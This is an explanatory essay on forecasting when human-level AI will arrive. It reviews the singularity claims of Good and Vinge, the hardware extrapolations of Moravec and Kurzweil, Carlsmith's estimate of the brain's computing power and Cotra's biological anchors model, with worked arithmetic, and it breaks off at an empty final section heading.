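# Human-level AI within a lifetime: can its arrival be projected like an engineering project?

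## What is claimed, and what an engineering projection requires

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they do. There is no agreed test for when a system has reached that level. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of published predictions, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) took the phrase to mean a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance", and gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its less ambiguous modern name. Forecasters have since written their own definitions of AGI, some far more demanding than others, so a predicted date means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

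Many people expect human-level AI within the lifetimes of people now alive. Some of them expect a singularity to follow, a period when machines more intelligent than people drive technological change that is too fast or too strange to foresee.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of the claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he believed human survival depended on building one early. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ..." (reproduced at organism.earth). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

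The best-known later statement is by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for about thirty years, so he gave specific dates to avoid the same vagueness. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The twentieth century, the period Good named, ended without an ultraintelligent machine, and about four years of Vinge's range remain.

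Both men set their threshold above human level. Vinge thought this would hardly affect the date, because people who could build a machine equal to themselves would soon build a superior one.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" had more than one meaning before Vinge adopted it. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". In Vinge's reading, von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge's own use of the term requires superhuman intelligence.

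Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and an advocate of the intelligence-explosion view, sorted uses of the term "singularity" into three schools, each with a mild and a strong form.

- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so each period brings more change than the last. In the strong form the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and forecasters can read off the date at which a technology will arrive. Yudkowsky names Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, as an advocate.
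- An event horizon. Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from anything before it. In the strong form no one can predict that future at all, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart. Anyone who could say where the chess computer Deep Blue would move would have to play at Deep Blue's level. This is Vinge's sense.
- An intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In the strong form each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process meets physical limits. This is Good's sense.

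The strong forms conflict, although the mild forms support one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the world of 2099. On the strong event-horizon view, that description is worthless. On the strong explosion view, Moore's law is far too slow, because minds running at the speed of transistors would be doing the research by then.

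The three claims conflict almost entirely over what happens after human-level AI arrives. A forecaster can extend a trend up to that point and stay neutral on all three. Vinge came close to this when he used the record of computer hardware to date an event beyond which, in his words, "our models must be discarded". The explosion argument covers what would follow if someone built the machine, but it contains no date. Good's estimate that this would happen in the "twentieth century" was a separate judgment.

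It helps, then, to keep human-level AI and the singularity apart when assigning probabilities. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, did this with three events. A is human-level AI within 100 years, B is that AI rapidly raising its own intelligence far above ours, and C is a transformation that leaves the world unrecognisable. C needs B and B needs A, so

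p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put the probability of human-level AI within the century (A) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, that of runaway self-improvement (B) given A in the same range, and that of transformation (C) given B between 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.002, or one chance in 500, and multiplying the high ends gives about 0.73. He narrowed the ranges for people of moderate views, which gives a product between about 1% and 50%. The ranges reflect his own sense of what counts as overconfidence and are not based on data. Separating the steps is still useful because it shows how someone could consider human-level AI likely and the singularity unlikely. For example, a person at the edge of his moderate ranges could assign 0.8 to A, 0.2 to B given A, and 0.3 to C given B, and so give the singularity less than 5%.

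### How much time a lifetime allows

The lifetime claim is that human-level AI will arrive while people now alive are still living. Someone who is 40 in 2026 will turn 80 in 2066 and 90 in 2076. A child born in 2026 will turn 74 in 2100 and may well live past that year. If the youngest count, the claim therefore allows more than seventy years, compared with about four for a claim that human-level AI will arrive by 2030.

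People often argue about the short-range claim and the lifetime claim as if they were one. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI has a 1% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 on, provided it has not already arrived. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, and the chance that it arrives by the end of 2100 is 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or about 52.5%. If new evidence ruled out arrival by 2030 but the yearly 1% still held from 2031, the chance by the end of 2100 would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50.5%, which is only about two percentage points lower.

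Real evidence will seldom separate the near-date claim from the lifetime claim this cleanly. If present methods stalled for good, a sensible forecaster would lower the yearly chance of human-level AI for later decades as well, and a proof that no computer could do human intellectual work would refute both claims. But a missed deadline or a disappointing model is mostly evidence about the near date. The lifetime claim is harder to overturn, but it is also hard to test, and few of the people who make it will be alive in 2100 to be held to it.

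### What makes a forecast an engineering projection

An engineering projection specifies a target, measures the distance to it and the rate of progress toward it, and gives a reason to expect that rate to continue. It also assumes that no gap remains that only a discovery could fill.

The target has to be definite enough that people who disagree now could agree later on whether someone had reached it. Armstrong and Sotala cite Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They say this prediction needs no rewording, unlike a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader must first work out what would count as an Omega point.

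A projection needs a unit for measuring distance. For computing, this is usually the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works, while a count of FLOPs measures the total work in a computation. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, does 10²² FLOP. Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers over many examples until its outputs improve. The number of FLOPs this takes is the model's training compute. Because these figures span many powers of ten, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

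People can measure the same gap in the same unit and still get very different answers. Vinge describes a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where participants debated how far hardware was from the power of the human brain. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines ten orders short. The majority expected parity in ten to forty years. If computers double in power every two years (a round figure, for the arithmetic only), a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 10 doublings, or 20 years, to close, which puts parity in 2012. A gap of ten orders takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years, which puts it in 2058.

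A forecaster needs to know why a trend holds to judge how long it will last. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish causal models, which are standard in physics and in which a change in the facts changes the conclusion in a known way, from models that simply extend a trend. Moore's law is their example of a trend model that has worked very well. They still ask what drives it, because someone who knows only the curve cannot tell which circumstances would end it.

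Missing discoveries are the hardest to judge. Past engineering projects range from those that needed no new discoveries to those that depended on them. A chip maker planning its next manufacturing process knows the transistor density it wants, the density it has, and how long earlier steps of that size took. Its engineers understand the physics, but they still need tooling, money and time to get enough working chips from each wafer. The company can therefore give reasons for its projected date, even though that date may slip.

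Someone forecasting powered flight in 1890, by contrast, could project only part of what was needed. Birds proved that heavy things can fly, and engines were getting lighter per horsepower. Extending that trend would have given a year when an engine became light enough to carry itself and a pilot, but not a year when someone would learn to control the machine. Nobody knew how to balance and steer it in the air, and the published figures on the lift of wings were poor, so a forecast based only on engines might have named the right year, but only by luck. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 after working on both problems with gliders and their own wind tunnel.

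Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, offers an intermediate case, which Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts. In the early twentieth century, no one had the engineering expertise or the metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles. But engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures fairly well, and those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. Known physics was enough to show that orbital flight was possible, but not to predict the year it would happen.

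Neither founding statement is an engineering projection by these criteria. Good wrote in the same paper that designing the machine would require understanding "more about the human brain or human thought or both", a discovery that had yet to be made and for which he gave no schedule. Vinge comes closer, since he based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware. But he expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation". He had no measure of how much software work remained, and allowed for it only by supposing that the machines would come after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

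### What a projection of human-level AI has to assume

Forecasts also rest on assumptions that forecasters may not notice. Armstrong and Sotala recommend writing these down, because experts otherwise exchange broad arguments that don't address each other's points, whereas evidence may settle whether a narrow assumption is true. A projection of human-level AI needs the first five assumptions below, and a projection of the singularity also needs the sixth.

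1. Computation can reproduce human intellectual ability. The physicist Roger Penrose has speculated that intelligence may depend on quantum effects, which would count against this. The philosopher John Searle's well-known argument against machine minds bears on it less, since it concerns consciousness, and a machine that behaved exactly like a person would leave it standing.
2. Enough computing power will exist, at a price someone will pay.
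3. Methods that turn the computing power into ability will exist, because the present ones suffice or because researchers find the rest in time.
4. Money, chips, electrical power and data keep coming at the rate the trend requires.
5. No one stops the work, and no catastrophe does. Vinge thought a ban would fail, because the economic and military advantage of automation is so large that a prohibition only ensures that someone else gets there first. Nielsen put the chance of a major regression of civilisation within a century at no less than a few percent.
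6. AI speeds up AI research, by enough that the gains build on one another.

These assumptions have different consequences if they fail. If computation cannot reproduce human ability, more time will not help. If money or electricity runs short, the result is usually delay. At half the speed, a trend that was to reach its target in 20 years takes 40. A forecast for the 2040s would then be wrong, but the lifetime claim could still be true, even for many people who are already adults.

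The sharpest disagreement is over whether present methods are enough. Some hold that they are, provided researchers keep improving them at the same rate, and that forecasters can therefore project human-level AI from measured trends. Others hold that it requires discoveries no one can schedule. Armstrong and Sotala cite the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. A third group takes no position on whether anything is missing. They hold that no one knows enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and that a forecaster can at most spread probability over many decades.

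## Projection from computer hardware: Moravec and Kurzweil

The oldest quantitative forecasts of human-level AI use the human brain's computing power, measured in operations per second, as their target. A forecaster estimates that figure, plots how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys each year, and extends the trend until it reaches the estimate. The method has a target, a unit and a rate of progress with a long record, so it meets most of the requirements for an engineering projection. But it projects only the hardware, and human-level AI also requires knowing what software to run.

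### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent years writing programs that let robots see. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a similar job by detecting edges and movement. Moravec used this similarity to estimate the computing power equivalent to nerve tissue, and set out the calculation as a multiplication in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

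1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten such images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
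4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match that speed, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, and took this as support for his estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the computing power to match Kasparov, an efficiency of one third might have seemed plausible too.

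The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to surpass the brain's computing power within a decade. But supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person when people were cheaper. He therefore based his date for human-level machines on when about $1,000 would buy computing power equal to the brain's. The computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, and in home computers before 2030.

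Moravec's date follows from his figures. In 1998, an AI program typically ran on about 500 MIPS. It needed 200,000 times as much computing power, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Doubling every 12 months would provide that around 2016, every 18 months around 2024, and every two years around 2033. His forecast therefore allowed for some slowing from the pace of the 1990s.

Moravec had made a more hopeful version of the argument in 1978. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million and suggested that engineers could close it in ten years. Twenty years later the gap remained, at least on the machines AI researchers used. Moravec blamed budgets. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program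 still had about 1 MIPS in 1990. He took AI's slow progress over those decades as evidence that computing power determines how fast the field advances.

### Kurzweil's brain estimate and the date it gives

Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a higher target. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he compared several estimates based on working models of brain regions. Moravec's estimate from the retina was 10¹⁴. A model of how people locate sounds, built by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts and his colleagues, also gave about 10¹⁴ when Kurzweil scaled it up. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

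Kurzweil took the agreement between these estimates as a sign that the method works. However, all three regions handle sensation or movement and are among the best-understood parts of the brain, so the agreement is weak evidence about how much computation is needed for reasoning or planning.

Kurzweil based his date on a short calculation. A personal computer in 2005, which he treated as $1,000 worth of computing, did a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. Matching a brain required 10¹⁶, ten million times more, or about 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2028. Kurzweil's chart showed the doubling time shrinking, so he got 2025. He then moved the date up to about 2020, arguing that specialised chips and the idle time of computers on the internet would provide more computing for the same money.

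Kurzweil expected the software to take "about a decade longer" than the hardware, or until about 2030, which fits his date of 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test.

### How much the brain estimate matters

Critics can easily dispute the figure of 10¹⁶, but Kurzweil pointed out that correcting it would change his projected date little. He calculated that if the figure were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. The delay would be about 15 years if it were a million times too low, and about 21 years if it were a billion times too low. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so making up for a thousandfold error never takes more than ten doublings.

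The projected date depends on how long the computing power available per dollar takes to double. The table starts from 10⁹ operations per second for $1,000 in 2005 and gives the year in which $1,000 would buy as much computing as various estimates of the brain's, if the doubling time stays constant.

| Operations per second needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
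|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2018 | 2025 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2038 | 2055 | 2071 |
| 10²¹ | 2045 | 2065 | 2085 |

A thousandfold error in the estimate of required computing power moves the date by ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by twenty if it doubles every two years. The slower rate also moves the date based on Kurzweil's own estimate from 2028 to 2052, so the growth rate is a better target for critics of the date than the estimate of required computing power.

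The most thorough review of the brain figure is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, and on that basis considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second a plausible range. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and saw a chance of under 10% that more than 10²¹ is needed. All these figures assume that someone has the right software.

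Carlsmith trusted Moravec's method less, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody is sure how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent models of retinal cells suggest it takes more than Moravec allowed. Carlsmith also stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

This uncertainty matters less for the lifetime claim than it seems to. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, even 10²¹ operations per second will be available for $1,000 by 2085. Hardware at this price would become the obstacle this century only if the trend slowed a good deal more than that or stopped.

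### What the money actually bought

Carlsmith's report also gives prices from 2020, fifteen years after Kurzweil's book. Nvidia's V100, a chip that AI developers used widely, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost roughly $10,000, or about 10¹³ FLOP per second per $1,000. The 2005 figure was a little over 10⁹, so performance per dollar grew about ten-thousandfold, doubling every 13 to 14 months. This comparison overstates the trend, because the 2005 figure is for a whole general-purpose computer and the 2020 figure is for a bare chip designed for the kind of arithmetic AI needs. Growth was still fast after allowing for that difference.

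Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ by around 2020, a thousand times more than the V100's price implies. To meet even his more cautious date of 2025, prices would have had to halve every six months from 2020, and they fell far more slowly. If the pace of 2005 to 2020 had continued, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ around 2031. At that pace, Moravec's lower target of 10¹⁴ would have come within reach around 2024, in the decade he named.

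The largest machines reached this level much sooner. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. By 2020 its successor, Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, had reached 4 × 10¹⁷, above Carlsmith's plausible range. So a machine with something like the brain's raw computing power has existed for years, though such power was still expensive in 2020.

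### The law of accelerating returns

Moravec extended a trend in one industry, while Kurzweil claimed to have found a law behind it, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that any evolutionary process, whether in living things or technology, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. He added that success attracts money, which speeds growth further.

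For computers he put this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones. Then W grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dW/dt = kW

The solution is an ordinary exponential, with a constant doubling time. If spending on computers also rises exponentially and adds to the growth of knowledge, the result is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil's data seemed to show this. In his 2001 essay he found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He fitted the twentieth century with this formula for calculations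 per second per $1,000:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023, close to his estimate for one human brain. It gives about 10¹⁵ for 2020, a hundred times more than the V100's price implies. These rough figures suggest that computing power kept growing exponentially after 2005, but that the doubling time stopped shrinking.

Neither curve ever reaches infinity. An exponential has a finite value on every date, however far ahead, and so does a double exponential. A true mathematical singularity needs a stronger kind of feedback, such as growth in proportion to the square of the quantity:

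dW/dt = kW²

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight years, the next four, the next two, and so on, the quantity passes every finite limit within sixteen years. Kurzweil's equations don't have this property, and he agreed that growth rates stay finite. He uses "singularity" to mean a period of change so fast that people without enhanced minds could not follow it.

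The curve alone therefore can't give the year 2045, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold. He estimated that by the early 2030s the computers built each year would match the computing power of all human brains, about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He did not count this as the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so spending a trillion dollars a year would add a billion times the computing power of all human brains each year. For that reason he set the singularity at 2045. The law gives no reason to choose a billion, and a different multiple would have given a different date on the same curve.

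### Selected milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil supported the law with two kinds of chart, which deserve different amounts of trust. One shows the cost of computing on successive machines. The other shows milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them.

The milestone charts have a selection problem. People who list turning points tend to include many from recent centuries and few from remote ages, partly because they know recent history better. A list with one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million and one from ten million will show shrinking gaps whatever the true rate of change was. Kurzweil answered that he had combined fifteen lists by different compilers, all of which showed the acceleration. But the compilers could easily share a bias toward recent events.

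The physicist Theodore Modis, whose milestone data Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from such data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted the milestones with both an exponential and a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now fall. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a forecaster can't tell the two apart from early data alone. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, another physicist, divided the number of important innovations each year by world population and found that the rate had peaked in 1873. He also had to rely on someone's list of important innovations, so his result has the same selection problem.

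Kurzweil accepted that every technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over as the old one flattens, so overall growth stays exponential. Computing had already gone through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moravec added that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers gave detailed reasons why integrated circuits could not shrink much further. The industry then solved the problems they listed, often with methods that had existed in laboratories for years.

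This is a reasonable answer for the price of computing, which is measurable and has a long record. It gives a forecaster grounds to expect that engineers will find a successor, though it can't guarantee that one will be ready on time. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. The growth continued by a different route. The V100 was still a silicon chip, and got much of its speed from doing many calculations at once.

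### The software

Kurzweil called computing power "necessary but not sufficient" for human levels of ability. He expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, work out what each region does, and write programs that do the same. Brain scanners were improving exponentially, and Watts's model of hearing showed that researchers could turn knowledge of brain tissue into a working program.

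Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which by his estimate compress to between 30 and 100 million, and only part of that describes the brain. The complexity of an adult brain comes mostly from experience and repeated patterns. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later disputed Kurzweil's confidence that researchers could decipher the brain on schedule. The genome argument does little to support that confidence, because a short design can still take a long time to discover.

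Moravec had faced a similar objection from his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy's view that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec replied by pointing to how particular skills had developed. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-coded rules at about 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and they did better. He expected programs to rely more on learning as computers became more powerful.

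In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson tested the idea that computer power sets the pace of AI progress by asking whether AI would advance faster if a few researchers got supercomputers and the rest lost their jobs. Carlsmith quotes Moravec as saying in the same exchange that he thought computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

Events since then have favoured Moravec's account of where ability would come from. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain's cells, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and other data. They were not built by scanning a brain and copying its circuits. No one has got comparable results from computers nearly as slow as the ones McCarthy thought sufficient, which ran at about 1 MIPS. But researchers also needed better methods for building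 and training the networks, not just faster hardware.

Kurzweil had also described this route, writing in 2001 that developers could train large neural networks to understand language and then have computers "read all of the world's literature". He expected machines to be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century. But he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario", and he expected the software to come largely from progress in neuroscience. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, it will probably not be for the reason he gave in 2005.

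In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil again gave 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That is a harder test than passing for human in conversation, since a system could pass and still fail at much of the work people are paid for.

Training also undermines the $1,000 threshold, because a company can spread the cost of training a program over all its copies. Moravec thought nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar machine to creating one artificial person, but he also noted that a factory could train a program once on a large computer and copy it into any number of cheap robots. Developers therefore did not have to wait for brain-scale computing to become a household purchase. Carlsmith cites a 2020 estimate that training a leading AI system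 can take a month and cost $100 million.

A forecaster can use the brain's operations per second to estimate roughly how much computation it takes to run a human-level system, but training one takes far more. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network called ResNet-152, which needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. He describes training as a way of turning computation and data into software that no one would otherwise know how to write. If he is right, a forecaster can measure at least part of the software problem in computation, as with hardware, by estimating how much it would take to train a system with human abilities.

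## Projection from training compute: the biological anchors model

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model with roughly human abilities and when someone could afford that much. The report tied the amount to several quantities from biology, and readers began calling the model Bio Anchors. It is the fullest attempt so far to project human-level AI like an engineering project, with a stated target, an estimate in FLOP of the gap to it, and a rate of progress based on measured trends.

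Cotra's target was "transformative AI", software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that this meant an economy growing ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. To have something whose cost she could estimate, she imagined a single trained model that would have this effect once many copies were at work. A "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well and as cheaply would qualify. Something a little less capable might too, so her target is close to human-level AI but slightly easier to reach.

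### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra started from Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and raised it tenfold for an artificial model, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. An eye, for example, is sharper and smaller than a camera and takes fewer resources to make. The tenfold increase is a judgment. Scott Alexander noted in his review of the report, *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), that the comparisons between natural and human designs span five orders of magnitude.

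A model of that size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had about 10¹¹. Larger models need more training examples, and Cotra used scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how language models improve as they grow, to estimate how many. She still had to decide how long one example lasts.

She called this the effective horizon length, meaning how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every word. A program learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback from a win or loss. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which can take years. She estimated that training would require roughly H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the horizon in seconds of the model's experience. This comes from multiplying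 10¹⁶ FLOP per second by H seconds per example and about 10¹⁴ examples. A horizon of one second gives 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand seconds (17 minutes) gives 10³³, and a million seconds (12 days) gives 10³⁶.

Nobody knew which horizon human work requires. If writing a book comes down to writing one good sentence after another, a short one will do. If a writer can only learn from the reception of whole books, it has to be very long. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, says that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Cotra used three ranges of horizon as three separate anchors, and added three more that take other routes:

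- The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, this is only 10²⁴. After adjusting for, among other things, the lower efficiency of human designs, Cotra arrived at 10²⁸.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Alexander's round numbers are 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, which makes 10⁴¹. Nearly all the animals are tiny worms called nematodes.
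- The genome anchor assumes a brain-scale model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, and a horizon of years. It stands for a search over compact recipes for a brain, carried out more efficiently than evolution did.

The table gives the median requirement for each anchor from *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The weights are as Alexander lists them.

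| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-scale model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-scale model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-scale model, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round, as 15% and 20% respectively, which would move the median only a little.

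Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because every model so far had needed more practice than a person to learn a task. She also reasoned that if a million dollars could have bought transformative AI in 2020, someone would very likely have bought it already. People who expected it within five years complained that this came close to ruling out their view in advance. Weighting all six anchors equally barely changed her median, but it substantially changed the probability of transformative AI within the next five or ten years.

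The last row covers the possibility that a necessary discovery is missing. Cotra gave a 10% chance that none of the anchors would suffice with the methods of 2020, and lowered it to 3% by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs. Someone who thinks a discovery is probably missing would assign this row a much higher probability, and the compute data can't be used to determine the right figure.

### When someone could pay

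In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of the table, would have cost 10¹⁸ dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected three trends that would close the gap.

- Spending. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and the figure to double about every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
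- The price of computation. She had it halve every two and a half years and level off after a total gain of six orders of magnitude. That is half of what the previous 75 years had brought, and she called it a guess.
- Algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less computation. She had the requirement halve every two to three years, with a different limit for each anchor.

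Combining these trends with the spread of requirements gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, says these results were close to her overall view at the time. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

The projection is better evidence that human-level AI will arrive within a lifetime than that it will arrive in any particular year. Using his own estimates, Alexander changed the weights in Cotra's spreadsheet, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved only to about 2065. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful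 for setting bounds.

The computation of all evolution is a weaker upper bound than people tend to assume. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that rerunning evolution would also take computation to simulate the world the animals lived in. Cotra thought simulating the brains would probably take most of the computation, but she wasn't sure.

### Distance divided by speed

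A much simpler calculation comes surprisingly close to her median. Multiply training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year, and the result is effective compute. If it grows by a constant factor g each year, then

years needed = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(g).

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude higher. Cotra projects that spending on training will double every two years, which is growth of 1.41 times a year. Falling compute prices contribute another factor of 1.32 a year, and algorithmic progress a factor of about 1.3. Together, these multiply effective training compute by about 2.4 a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. At that rate, meeting the requirement would take about 32 years from 2020, which gives 2052.

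The exact match is partly luck. In the real model, every requirement is a wide probability distribution, spending jumps before 2025, and all three trends eventually hit limits. The same calculation in dollars makes the spending limit clearer. The cost of training has to fall by a factor of a million, from 10¹⁸ dollars to the roughly one trillion that someone might pay. Cheaper computation and better methods together reduce the cost by a factor of about 1.7 a year, so this takes about 26 years, until 2046. Spending would reach a trillion dollars at about the same time.

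### The 2026 reckoning

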